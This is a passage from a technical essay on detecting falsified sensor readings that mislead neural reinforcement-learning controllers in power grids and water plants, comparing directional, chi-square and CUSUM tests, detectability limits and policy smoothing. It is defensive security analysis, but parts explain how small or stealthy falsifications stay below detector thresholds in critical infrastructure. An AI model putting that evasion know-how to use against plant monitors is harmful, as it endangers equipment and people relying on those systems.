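In the 100-sensor example, an error of 0.5σ in every reading makes the values of two actions equal. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and independent between sensors, and that the difference between those values is linear in the readings. The plant can also predict each reading accurately from a source that the error does not affect, so the residual (the reading minus its prediction) contains only the sensor's noise and the error. Under these assumptions, three tests that each raise a false alarm on 1% of normal scans, where a scan is one set of readings from all 100 sensors, differ greatly in how often they detect the error.

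With separate thresholds, the 1% false-alarm rate has to be split across the 100 sensors, which puts each threshold at 3.89σ. A sensor that is off by 0.5σ reaches its threshold only if noise adds another 3.39σ, which has a probability of about 0.00036. The chance that at least one of the 100 sensors raises an alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.00036)¹⁰⁰, or 3.5%.

A joint chi-square test adds up the squared residuals, measured in noise units. In normal operation the sum has mean 100 and standard deviation 14, and it exceeds 135.8 on 1% of scans. An error of 0.5 noise units at each of the 100 sensors adds 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the mean and raises the standard deviation to 17, which increases that share to about 26%. This test is better because it includes small errors at every sensor, but it also includes noise in 99 directions that don't affect the decision. With 400 sensors and the same total error, the mean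 would still rise by 25, but the normal standard deviation would be 28.

The third test looks only in the direction to which the policy is sensitive. With $r$ for the residuals and $w$ for the gradient of the gap, it computes

$$T = -\frac{w \cdot r}{\sigma \|w\|_2} ,$$

which measures how far the residuals together push the policy toward the other action. In normal operation $T$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it exceeds 2.33 on 1% of scans. (The threshold applies in one direction only, because a push away from the switching point cannot flip the action.) An error that just closes the gap raises the mean of $T$ by $\rho_2/\sigma$, the flip distance in total size expressed in noise units. Here that is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so $T$ stays below 2.33 only if noise lowers it by more than 2.67. The test raises an alarm on 99.6% of scans.

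At one scan every four seconds, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every seven minutes. Few control rooms would accept that, so the table also gives results for one false alarm a month. Its last column assumes that the error persists and that each scan is tested separately.

| Test | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at one false alarm a month | Average time to detection at the monthly setting |
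|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 3.5% | 0.001% | 4 days |
| Joint chi-square | 26% | 0.2% | half an hour |
| Directional | 99.6% | 63% | 6 seconds |

The 63% understates how well the directional test works. An error of exactly 0.5σ per sensor flips the action only half the time, depending on the noise. The action flips when noise and error together close the gap, which happens when $T$ exceeds 5. The monthly setting raises an alarm when $T$ exceeds 4.67, so every flip raises an alarm on the same scan. An error of 0.7σ per sensor flips the action 98% of the time and raises an alarm 99% of the time.

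Under these assumptions, whoever causes the error can't hide it by keeping it small on each sensor. The directional test adds up the same 100 small contributions as the policy, so it can detect any error large enough to change the policy's action.

### What the directional test depends on

The direction $w$ comes from differentiating the network's Q functions at the current readings, which takes little computing. It changes with the state and the pair of actions, so a policy with many actions needs a test for each alternative. A tap changer with 33 positions, like Chung and Zhang's, would need 32 tests. Keeping their combined false alarms to one a month would raise the threshold from 4.67 to at most 5.33. Detection of the 0.5σ error would fall from 63% to no less than 37%, and detection of the 0.7σ error would stay at 95% or better.

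A linear gap is a stronger assumption, though some evidence from game-playing agents supports it. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports Korkmaz's finding that policies trained in different environments are sensitive to perturbations in similar directions, which suggests an approximately linear structure. But a policy could still have narrow regions of wrong actions near the current readings that the gradient at those readings would not reveal.

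The accuracy of the predictions matters most. Suppose the predictions for all 100 sensors share a common error with a standard deviation of 0.3σ. On a feeder, a wrong load forecast can cause this because it tends to move the predicted voltages at many nodes in the same direction. Each residual's standard deviation rises by only 4%, so an engineer who checked the sensors one at a time would hardly notice. But the common error adds up across sensors just as the harmful error does. The standard deviation of the weighted sum $w \cdot r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.32, and with the threshold raised to keep false alarms at 1%, detection falls from 99.6% to 23%.

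The source of the prediction is just as important. If it comes from the other meters' readings at the same moment, as in state estimation, the part of the error that fits the estimator's model leaves the residuals unchanged. An equal shift in 100 voltage readings may fit the model very well, since a real change in the substation's voltage would look much the same. The residuals would then contain little of the shift for the directional test to detect.

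*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) describes a method that needs no plant model. It fits a quadratic approximation to the policy's loss function around the current input and uses it to detect inputs that lie along a sensitive direction. In experiments on Atari games, the method remained effective even against perturbations optimised to circumvent it. However, a game screen has thousands of pixels and no measurement noise, so these results do not show how often the method would raise false alarms on a feeder.

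### Accumulating evidence over time

A plant that cannot predict its readings in the sensitive direction can still gain a great deal from patience. Noise averages out over time and a constant bias does not. The mean of $N$ independent residuals has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so a test on the mean with false-alarm probability α needs a threshold of $z_\alpha \sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. To miss a bias δ with probability no more than β, the bias must exceed that threshold by another $z_\beta \sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Setting δ equal to the sum of the two and solving for $N$ gives

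$$N \approx \left( \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta} \right)^2 .$$

For 0.1% false alarms and 1% misses, $z_\alpha$ is 3.09 and $z_\beta$ is 2.33. A constant bias of 0.5σ in a single sensor then takes 118 readings to detect, which is eight minutes at one reading every four seconds. If consecutive blocks of readings are tested and only one false alarm a month is allowed, detection takes 137 readings, or nine minutes. A check on single readings with the same monthly limit has a threshold of 4.8σ, almost ten times this bias. Halving the bias quadruples the number of readings needed. A sensor that reports once an hour would take five days to supply 118 readings.

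Averaging in fixed blocks is clumsy because a bias can begin in the middle of a block. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, includes it among its detectors and traces it to work by Page in 1954. For a residual with mean zero in normal operation, the rule is

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + r_k - b), \qquad S_0 = 0 .$$

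At each reading, the test adds the new residual $r_k$ to the running score and subtracts a fixed slack $b$. If the result is negative, the score is set to zero. When the score exceeds a threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets the score to zero. With a slack of 0.25σ and residuals of 0.9σ, −0.6σ, 1.2σ and 0.4σ, the score goes to 0.65σ, 0, 0.95σ and 1.1σ. In normal operation the slack lowers the score by 0.25σ per reading on average, so it keeps returning to zero. With a bias of 0.5σ, the score instead rises by 0.25σ per reading on average.

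With this slack and one reading every four seconds, a threshold of about 21σ gives one false alarm a month. A bias of 0.5σ then raises an alarm after about 82 readings on average, or five and a half minutes. A bias of 2σ takes 13 readings on average, while a single-reading threshold of 4.8σ would take about 390 to detect the same bias.

The same idea works for many sensors at once. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM whose running score is a vector. Each update adds the new vector of standardised residuals to the score, then shortens the result by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. The detector raises an alarm when the vector's length exceeds a threshold. Residuals that keep pointing the same way add up, while noise in changing directions mostly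 cancels.

All these figures assume that the prediction stays independent of the bias. An ordinary Kalman filter does not guarantee this, because it corrects its estimate with every reading, including false ones. When Lakshminarayana and colleagues' one-sensor filter is applied to a plant whose state has no tendency to return to any particular value, it closes 27% of the remaining difference between its prediction and the reading at each step. The residual caused by a constant bias therefore almost vanishes after ten readings. However long the test runs, these residuals add up to only 3.7 times the bias. For a bias of 0.5σ, the total is 1.85σ, far below a CUSUM threshold of 21σ.

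A plant that returns to a known equilibrium is easier to protect, because false readings keep differing from what its model predicts. For other plants, the check needs a reference that the sensor bias cannot affect, such as an occasional reading from a separate, protected meter.

### Brief errors and errors that change sign

The obvious objection to accumulating errors over time is that an error need not persist. A single bad command at a critical moment, such as switching a capacitor wrongly during an evening peak, may be all that matters. A CUSUM with a threshold of 21σ would barely register the error behind it, since a single error of 5σ adds only 4.75σ to the score, which then falls back. *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that CUSUM suits sustained changes and may do less well against brief anomalies.

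A test of each scan has to catch such an error, and the directional test can if the prediction is good enough. Engineers can run it alongside a CUSUM and divide the permitted false alarms between the two. This raises the thresholds only slightly, because they rise slowly as false alarms become rarer. Halving the directional test's allowance of one false alarm a month raises its threshold from 4.67 to about 4.81.

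If an error changes sign, its positive and negative residuals cancel in the running score. Urbina and colleagues prevent this by accumulating the absolute value of the residual, but this makes detection much slower. A bias of 0.5σ raises the average absolute residual only from 0.80σ to 0.90σ. By the same reasoning as before, the number of readings needed for 0.1% false alarms and 1% misses rises from 118 to about 1,200, or from eight minutes to 80.

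If the directional statistic $T$ is available, a CUSUM of $T$ is a quicker remedy. An error may have to push the voltage readings up in one state and down in another to change the action, but $T$ uses the current gradient, so it measures the push toward the switching point in both cases. The contributions therefore have the same sign, and the CUSUM accumulates them. With the slack and threshold given above, each flip in the 100-sensor example adds at least 4.75 to the score, so an unbroken run of flips raises an alarm by the fifth.

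### Limiting what an undetected error can do

A check that misses some errors may be good enough if those errors can do little damage. Urbina and colleagues make this argument for conventional controllers. They assume an adversary who knows the plant's model, the test and its threshold, and who always stays below the threshold. The detection rate against such an adversary is zero by definition, so they instead compare tests by the largest deviation that undetected errors can cause per unit of time, at a given average time between false alarms. With a good check, false readings must stay close to the model's predictions to go undetected, which limits how far the plant can drift.

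The advantage of memory is easy to derive. A threshold of 4.8σ on single readings permits a residual of nearly 4.8σ at every reading, indefinitely. If a CUSUM of absolute residuals with slack $b$ and threshold $\tau$ has raised no alarm in $N$ readings, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} |r_k| \leq \tau + N b .$$

With a slack of 1σ and a threshold of 20σ, the average absolute residual over 1,000 readings can be at most 1.02σ.

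Urbina and colleagues tested the argument on a room-sized water treatment plant. One tank has a warning level of 0.8 m and overflows at 1.1 m, so an error that hides 0.3 m of water causes a spill. A single-reading test could miss errors that cause a spill unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. A CUSUM test prevented such spills with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is still more than eight a day, and the estimate is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

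The result for acidity was less reassuring. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. Undetected errors could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes when the check used a linear model or a smaller nonlinear one, and in a little over five minutes with the best nonlinear model. No model prevented the drop. Better checks delayed it, which helps only if an operator or an automatic system can use the extra time.

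Their other experiments show how much the prediction contributes. On data from a working water utility, a model that used two closely correlated signals limited the damage more than a model that used one, as long as only one of the two was false. In a simulation of grid frequency, models that used the control commands did about ten times better than models that extrapolated from past readings. They also found that a controller with an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, removed the lasting effect of falsified commands but not of falsified readings.

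None of the controllers in these experiments was a neural network, and the argument is weaker for neural controllers. The water plant's acid pump switches on above pH 7.05 and off below 6.95. If the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the pump switches at a true pH 0.05 lower than intended, so limiting the error also limits how wrong the controller's behaviour can be. A neural policy may have switching points that no engineer chose, and an average error well below 1σ can push a reading across one of them. The CUSUM still limits the error in the readings, but this no longer limits how wrong the action can be.

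### Comparing actions instead of readings

A consistency check can catch a small perturbation by testing its effect on the action. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) built such a check for policies that play Atari games. They trained a separate network to predict the current screen from earlier screens and actions. The policy processes both the predicted and observed screens, and the check raises an alarm if the two resulting distributions over actions differ by more than a threshold. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted screen.

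They tested the check on five games with perturbations of at most 0.003 of the pixel range, less than one grey level out of 255. They perturbed half of the time steps and counted only the perturbations that changed the action. Their check compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images, and the agents kept good scores even when a large share of the screens was perturbed. In Pong, they repeated the test with predictors saved at different stages of training, and the check improved as the predictions became more accurate.

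The method suits the problem of small errors because it does not depend on their size. Suppose the prediction is exact, noise alone changes the action on a fraction μ of scans, and a falsified reading changes it with probability $p$. A check that raises an alarm whenever the observed and predicted readings lead to different actions then has a false-alarm rate of μ and a detection rate of $p$. This holds for Q functions of any shape, including those with narrow regions of wrong actions. An error that changes actions much more often than noise does therefore cannot remain hidden from this check.

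In the 100-sensor example, μ is 3 in 10 million, or one false alarm every five months. If the gap were 0.2 instead of 0.5, noise would flip the action on 2.3% of scans and cause a false alarm every three minutes. Next to a switching point, half of the scans would raise a false alarm. The simple tap-changer rule described earlier, which moves one step for every 0.00625 p.u. of voltage, would also raise frequent false alarms over its whole range. With σ = 0.001 p.u. and voltages spread evenly between switching points, noise alone changes the chosen tap position on about 13% of readings, or once every 31 seconds.

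Errors in the prediction have the same effect as extra noise. The common prediction error of 0.3σ that weakened the directional test would make the observed and predicted actions differ on 4.8% of scans in the 100-sensor example. At one scan every four seconds, that is a false alarm every 84 seconds, though the policy flips only once in five months. Lin and colleagues' results do not show how serious this is for a plant, because Atari screens have no sensor noise and an alarm's precision is much higher when half of the inputs are false than when almost none are. If a check had 99% detection and 1% false alarms, about 99% of its alarms would be correct when half of the inputs were false, but only about one in a thousand would be correct when one reading in 100,000 was false.

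An engineer can reduce the false alarms by comparing the gap between Q values instead of the chosen actions, and raising an alarm only when the gap changes by more than noise and prediction error would explain. This is the directional test again, and it also needs an accurate prediction. Ignoring disagreements in states where the gap is small also reduces them, but leaves those states unprotected. The remaining option is to put a dead band around the switching points so that noise no longer switches the action. This changes the policy, and is the first clear case where the check depends on making the policy less sensitive.

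Lin and colleagues considered only an adversary who knows the policy but not the check. They say that defending against one who also knows the check is an open problem. They suggest that the stored earlier screens offer some protection, because the adversary would have to perturb more of the sequence to mislead the predictor, which would make the attack easier to detect. They also expect the method to work only where accurate prediction is possible, such as in simulations and controlled indoor robotics. A feeder with few meters and changing loads is a less favourable setting.

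### What no test can detect

Information theory sets a limit for every check, including those that nobody has invented yet. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply it to agents with falsified observations. Let $P_1$ be the probability distribution of what the agent observes in normal operation and $P_2$ the distribution under falsification. If a test has false-alarm probability α and miss probability β, then

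$$\alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\leq\; \mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_2) .$$

The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under $P_1$ of $\log(P_1/P_2)$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, in which case every test flags falsified data as often as normal data. If the divergence is 0.1, no test with a 1% false alarm rate can detect more than about 13% of cases of falsified data.

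Franzmeyer and colleagues define an ε-illusory attack as the falsification that lowers the agent's reward most while keeping this divergence, measured over the whole sequence of observations and actions, at or below ε. They call the attack perfect when ε = 0. The definition limits how far the statistics of the false readings can differ from those of real ones, but not the size of the false readings, so an attack can still do harm when the environment is itself random. In a toy problem with one decision and two possible starting states, unrestricted falsification reduced the expected reward from 1 to 0, and perfectly undetectable falsification reduced it to 1/6. They conclude that software checks may not be enough and that plants may need hardware protection.

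Checks do better against small errors in Gaussian noise. If the prediction is exact, a constant error δ produces a divergence of $\|\delta\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$ per scan, and these divergences add up over successive scans. In the 100-sensor example, the error that closes the gap produces a divergence of 12.5 in a single scan. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the directional test is also the best possible test of one scan against that error. The following table applies the test to other flip distances, again for a linear gap and an error that just brings the two actions level.

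| Flip distance in total size | Flips from noise alone | Best possible detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 3 in 10 million | 99.6% |
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | 75% |
| 2σ | 1 in 44 | 37% |
| 1σ | 1 in 6 | 9% |

A sensor error that changes the controller's action is hard to detect only when ordinary noise would also change that action fairly often. A check could therefore protect a policy if ordinary noise rarely changes its actions, but only if the check uses an accurate prediction that the error cannot influence.

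A controller trained without a plant model may have no such prediction, only its learned Q values. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies what such a controller can detect using those values. The adversary replaces the sensor readings with ones generated from an imperfect model of the plant. The controller computes how far each observed step departs from the Bellman equation, which the true Q values satisfy, and averages the departures for each state-action pair.

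Suppose that the learned Q values are off by at most ε. In normal operation the averages eventually settle within (1+γ)ε of zero. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest amount, over all states and actions, by which the adversary's model gets the expected reward plus discounted next value wrong. Under falsification the averages settle at least $\Delta_{\min} - (1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ from zero. The two ranges are separate, and the test can guarantee detection without false alarms, if and only if

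$$\Delta_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon .$$

With γ = 0.995 and Q values accurate to 0.1, the adversary's model must be wrong by at least 0.4 everywhere for the test to detect it. If the falsification is present only a fraction ν of the time, $\nu \Delta_{\min}$ must exceed the same bound, so an adversary active 10% of the time must be wrong by at least 4. An adversary with a perfect model has $\Delta_{\min} = 0$ and escapes this test, just as a perfect illusory attack escapes every test.

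Rani and Franceschetti also prove that, for any detection method, the controller's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the adversary's. Their own method achieves proportional growth, with a factor of $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. They confirmed the proportionality by simulating a random walk over 11 states with γ = 0.4. The factor is about 9 at that value, but about 32 million at the 0.995 that Chung and Zhang use. The theorems cover finite sets of states and unlimited observation time, and the condition on $\Delta_{\min}$ applies only to this test. The results are still evidence that a controller which plans far ahead and has no plant model would have difficulty checking its own readings.

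Adding a small, secret random signal to a plant's control commands, a technique called dynamic watermarking, can make falsified readings easier to detect. Real readings contain the plant's response to the signal, which old or invented readings lack. Parameshwaran and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm whose camera images an adversary replaces with earlier recordings. Without the watermark, their detector recognised none of 30 replays. With it, the detector recognised 29, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds, using a probability score computed from the same evidence as their cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test. A backup controller that ignored the images and stopped the robot reduced the number of runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of a person's arm from 20 in 30 to none.

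The watermark also led to false alarms in six of 30 normal runs, compared with none before. The experiment used recorded images that lacked the response to the secret signal. A small error added to live readings leaves that response in place, so the detector would still have to distinguish the error from noise.

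## The case that the policy itself must be made smoother

Most of the checks described so far test the error in a sensor reading, but the harm comes from the command the policy computes from that reading. The plant responds to a wrong command just as its model predicts, so later residuals do not reveal that the command was wrong. If better sensors and predictions cannot shrink the undetected errors enough, the remaining remedy is to make the policy less sensitive to them. The conditions below are calculated from the earlier definitions and are not published theorems.

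### Why a plant model does not expose a wrong action

Suppose the voltage on the feeder is 0.970 p.u. with a capacitor on and would be 0.950 with it off. The sensor has σ = 0.001 p.u. and reads 0.003 too high, enough to make the policy switch the capacitor off. The detector's model receives the same "off" command as the capacitor, so it forecasts 0.950. The voltage falls to 0.950, and the sensor reads 0.953. Leaving noise aside, the residual is 3σ both before and after the switch, below the 4.8σ threshold, while the voltage has fallen by 20σ to the edge of the permitted band.

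Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the equations for a linear plant. The plant's state $x$ and the detector's estimate $\hat{x}$ follow

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + G\omega , \qquad \dot{\hat{x}} = A\hat{x} + Bu + Kr ,$$

where $u$ is the command, $\omega$ the outside disturbances, $r$ the residual and $K$ the gain with which the detector corrects its estimate. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the estimation error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

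$$\dot{e} = Ae + G\omega - Kr , \qquad r = Ce + \text{noise} + \text{falsified part of the reading} .$$

The term $Bu$ cancels, so the residual does not depend on the command at all, whether the command was right or wrong.

The cancellation is exact only if the model has the right $B$. With a wrong $B$, a large or unusual command increases the residual by the same amount whether or not the controller has good reason to send it. The cancellation also requires that the plant and model receive the same command. If someone altered the command on its way to the actuator, the residual would grow. Huisman and colleagues assume that this link is secure and that only sensor data can be false.

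A monitor could test the command instead. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) compute a region that contains every command possible while the plant stays within a set of known safe states and the residual stays below its threshold. A command outside this region means that false readings are driving the plant toward a dangerous state. The monitor, which they tested on a simulated three-tank system, needs only the control signal. It would not help with the capacitor, because "on" and "off" are both ordinary commands and the error is choosing the wrong one for the current voltage. The calculation also needs a linear model of the controller, which a neural policy does not have.

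### Comparing the flip distance with the threshold

The flip distance decides whether a check on the readings is enough. Let $x$ now be the true value at one sensor, $y$ the reading and $\hat{y}$ the predicted reading, and suppose that the prediction is never more than η from the truth. If the check raises no alarm, then $|y - \hat{y}| \leq \tau$, and so

$$|y - x| \;\leq\; |y - \hat{y}| + |\hat{y} - x| \;\leq\; \tau + \eta .$$

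The policy therefore chooses the same action as it would from the true value, provided that

$$\rho(x) > \tau + \eta .$$

Under this condition, every reading that flips the action also raises an alarm. Noise needs no separate allowance because $y$ already includes it. With a threshold of 4.8σ and a prediction error of at most 1σ, the flip distance must exceed 5.8σ.

If ρ is at most τ − η, or 3.8σ here, there is always a reading that flips the action without raising an alarm. If ρ is between 3.8σ and 5.8σ, whether such a reading exists depends on the size and direction of the prediction error at that moment.

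The 5.8σ figure is somewhat low. If the prediction stayed 1σ off in the same direction, a 4.8σ threshold would produce a false alarm about every 15 hours instead of once a month. A threshold of about 5.7σ would restore the monthly rate but raise the required flip distance to 6.7σ.

The same condition applies to a test of one direction across many sensors, with all quantities measured along that direction. The 100-sensor policy's flip distance is 5σ in total size and the directional test's threshold is 4.67σ, so the policy just meets the condition if the prediction is exact. But the shared prediction error of 0.3σ described earlier amounts to 3σ along the tested direction, so the threshold must rise to 14.8σ to keep false alarms at one a month. A shared error of one standard deviation then raises the required flip distance to 17.8σ, more than three times the policy's 5σ.

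Comparing actions instead of readings, as Lin and colleagues do, lowers the requirement only modestly. This check misses a wrong action only if the prediction itself leads the policy to the wrong action, which is impossible when ρ exceeds η. But it raises a false alarm whenever noise flips the action. If the plant stays in one state with a switching point on one side, that point must be at least 4.7σ away to keep false alarms to one a month, compared with 5.8σ when the check compares readings.

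Testing a policy with simulated noise can show that it fails the 5.8σ condition, but not that it passes. The isoperimetric bound implies that noise alone can flip the action in at most about 3 readings in a billion if the typical noisy reading is at least 5.8σ from a flip. At one reading every four seconds, that is at most about once in 38 years. So if simulated noise of the usual strength flips the action once in a million readings, the policy almost certainly fails the condition in that state.

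The condition also assumes that false readings cannot increase η. Huisman and colleagues point out that an undetected falsification can make the estimation error grow without limit while the residual stays in its normal range. They rule this out by assuming that the unaffected sensors alone are enough to keep this error bounded. If every sensor's readings may be false, this assumption holds only for plants that settle without control.

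### States near a switching point

If a policy switches between actions, no threshold meets the condition everywhere, because the flip distance falls to zero at each switching point. Every state within τ + η of a switching point fails the condition, and lowering τ shrinks this zone but cannot remove it.

For a capacitor with a single switching point and a voltage sensor with σ = 0.001 p.u., the zone extends 0.0058 p.u. to each side of that point and covers 12% of the permitted voltage band. If training produced a policy with five switching points whose zones did not overlap, the zones would cover 58% of the band.

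The tap-changer rule from earlier fails the condition at every voltage. Its switching points are 0.00625 p.u. apart, so even a voltage midway between two of them is only 3.1σ from each. The sensor's σ would have to be below 0.00054 p.u. for any voltage to meet the condition.

Making a switching policy smoother therefore means removing switching points that serve no purpose, such as those where an error in the learned Q values reverses the order of two actions over a narrow range of inputs. A capacitor controller needs one switching point and perhaps a dead band around it. The other four switching points in the example add to the uncovered voltages without improving control.

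### Continuous commands and the slope of a voltage controller

Many devices take continuous commands, so the relevant quantity is how far an undetected error can move the command. For a policy with Lipschitz constant $L$, the previous inequality gives

$$|\pi(y) - \pi(x)| \;\leq\; L\,(\tau + \eta) .$$

This bound holds in every state, because the policy has no switching points.

Solar inverters are a useful comparison because engineers have standardised their response to voltage. An inverter can raise the local voltage by injecting reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current line that flows back and forth without doing work, and lower the voltage by absorbing it. In volt-var mode, the inverter sets its reactive power as a function of the measured voltage, which typically pushes the voltage back toward nominal (Narang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2021, *An Overview of Issues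 Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements*).

The curve comes from IEEE 1547-2018, the standard for connecting such equipment to the grid. Narang and colleagues recommend its Category B for inverters. By default, a Category B inverter in this mode exchanges no reactive power when the voltage is between 0.98 and 1.02 p.u. Below 0.98, its injection rises linearly to 44% of its rated power at 0.92 p.u., and above 1.02 its absorption rises in the same way. Each ramp has a slope of 0.44/0.06, or about 7.3.

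Suppose the inverter's voltage sensor has σ = 0.002 p.u. The standard does not specify σ. It requires only that steady-state voltage measurements be accurate to 1% of nominal, which is five times this value. With τ + η = 5.8σ, the largest undetected error is 0.0116 p.u. On either ramp, this error changes the reactive power by at most 7.3 × 0.0116, or 0.085 of the rating. At nominal voltage it has no effect, because the reading stays in the flat part of the curve.

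The table compares this curve with three alternatives: the default for Category A, which covers less capable equipment; the steepest ramp the standard allows at the same 44% limit; and a hypothetical learned policy with a slope of 60.

| Controller | Slope | Scatter in output from noise alone | Largest undetected change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A default | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Category B default | 7.3 | 0.015 | 0.085 |
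| Steepest allowed ramp at 44% | 22 | 0.044 | 0.26 |
| Learned policy | 60 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

The limits are 0.44 in each direction, so a change of 0.70 is enough to take the learned policy from zero to full injection or full absorption. Going from one limit to the other requires a change of 0.88 and a slope of 76.

These figures assume that the error lasts long enough for the inverter to respond. The default response time is five seconds in Category B and ten in Category A, so a brief error moves the output less. Volt-var mode is also optional. By default an inverter keeps a constant power factor, so its reactive power does not depend on the voltage reading.

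Engineers would probably notice a slope of 60 on a single sensor, because noise alone would make the reactive power scatter by 12% of the rating. A policy that reads 20 voltages, with a slope of 3 for each, is harder to recognise. Each slope is less than half that of the Category B curve, and independent noise scatters the output by only 2.7% of the rating. But if all 20 readings are off by 0.0116 p.u. in the harmful direction, the output again moves by 70% of the rating. When each sensor has its own threshold, the relevant $L$ is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes, which is 60 for both policies.

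A limit on the slope also limits the loss of reward. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, prove this for plants whose rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state and the action. For small errors of size at most $d$ in the readings, a policy that outputs a definite action loses at most $\alpha L d$ of its expected total reward, where

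$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,L_P\right) .$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and $L_r$ and $L_P$ limit how fast the reward and the probabilities of the next state can change. The undetected error τ + η can take the place of $d$.

The resulting bound is often too large to be useful. With Chung and Zhang's discount factor of 0.995, α is 200 $L_r$ + 39,800 $R_{\max} L_P$, while the total reward cannot exceed 200 $R_{\max}$. Even for the Category B curve, where the change is 0.085, the bound is uninformative unless $L_P$ is below about 0.06. Halving $L$ still halves the bound. Wu and colleagues also caution that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant is not necessarily fragile, because the constant measures the policy's slope at its steepest point, which the plant may never reach.

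### Slope limits that stability already requires

Steep voltage controllers cause trouble even when every reading is correct. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, study inverters that each adjust their reactive power step by step according to the local voltage. For a single inverter, the deviation $v$ from nominal voltage follows

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - X\,u(v_t) ,$$

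where $u$ is the learned adjustment and $X$ is the voltage change per unit of reactive power. If $u$ has slope $k$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1 - Xk$. With $Xk = 2.5$, a deviation of 0.01 becomes −0.015, then 0.0225, and keeps growing. The loop is stable if $Xk$ is between 0 and 2, and Cui and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for many inverters.

They trained neural controllers on a simulated 33-bus feeder with and without this limit on the slope. The controllers trained without it produced large voltage oscillations. Those trained with it had an average cost of 0.36, compared with 0.44 for the best linear controllers, so in this case the limit left the networks enough freedom to outperform linear control. *Constraints on OPF Surrogates for Learning Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers* (2023) derives two alternative sets of slope limits for a related method, one suited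 to grids with relatively large generators and the other to grids with small ones.

These controllers add an adjustment to the previous output, whereas a volt-var curve sets the output directly and has a stricter limit. According to *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules of Inverters using Deep Learning* (2022), such curves are stable if the matrix of slopes times $X$ has a norm below 1. For one inverter, a slope of 60 is therefore guaranteed to be stable only where a full unit of reactive power changes the voltage by less than 1/60, or 0.017 p.u.

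This considerably weakens the argument based on a slope of 60. On such a feeder, the undetected change of 0.70 in reactive power moves the voltage by less than 0.0116 p.u., which is less than the sensor error that caused it. The total voltage change is also smaller than the total error for any number of inverters that meet the stability condition. So for local controllers of this kind, the stability limit also keeps the immediate effect of undetected errors small.

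A policy with many inputs can keep the feedback loop stable and still be sensitive to false readings. Suppose that ten of the 20 slopes in the earlier example are +3 and the other ten are −3. If the inverter's reactive power changes all 20 voltages by about the same amount, the contributions cancel and the loop is stable. An error whose signs match those of the slopes still moves the output by 0.70. Stability limits only the policy's response to changes that its own actions cause, and those actions may never cause this pattern of changes. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) train robots with separate sensitivity limits for different output directions. Similar limits on input directions could apply only to those that neither stability nor the checks cover.

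### How much access and better sensing change the result

All these worst cases assume that errors can occur at every sensor that affects the decision. If only five of the 20 sensors can give false readings, the slopes for those five sum to 15, and the largest undetected change falls from 0.70 to 0.17. Escudero and colleagues note that encrypting a sensor's channel prevents an adversary from altering it. Securing the other 15 sensors would therefore reduce the effect as much as dividing all the slopes by four.

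A directional test on the 20 sensors also helps, because it limits the error along the one direction that changes the output. If the threshold and prediction error in that direction again total 5.8σ, the undetected change is at most 3 × √20 × 0.0116, or 0.16. This accuracy may be realistic when the slopes alternate in sign, because prediction errors shared by all the sensors then largely cancel. If all the slopes have the same sign, shared errors add up and the undetected change can be larger.

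For continuous commands, a smoother policy and better sensing can partly substitute for each other, because the bound is the product of $L$ and τ + η. Limiting a policy of slope 60 to the 0.085 of the Category B curve without changing the policy requires making τ + η about eight times smaller. Averaging 67 independent readings would reduce the noise by that factor, but would add about four and a half minutes of delay at one reading every four seconds. Averaging also does not reduce errors in the prediction. A remaining model error of 0.002 p.u. can still move the output by 0.12, even with a noiseless sensor and a threshold of zero.

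A neural policy smoothed until its slope is too low may respond too weakly to a real voltage drop. *Co-design for Security and Performance* (2019) deals with a similar tradeoff. It chooses the controller and the estimator together to limit the effect of falsified readings, but requires a minimum level of performance. Without that requirement, the best solution would be to disconnect the feedback loop, so that falsified readings could not affect the controller, but the controller could then no longer hold the voltage steady.

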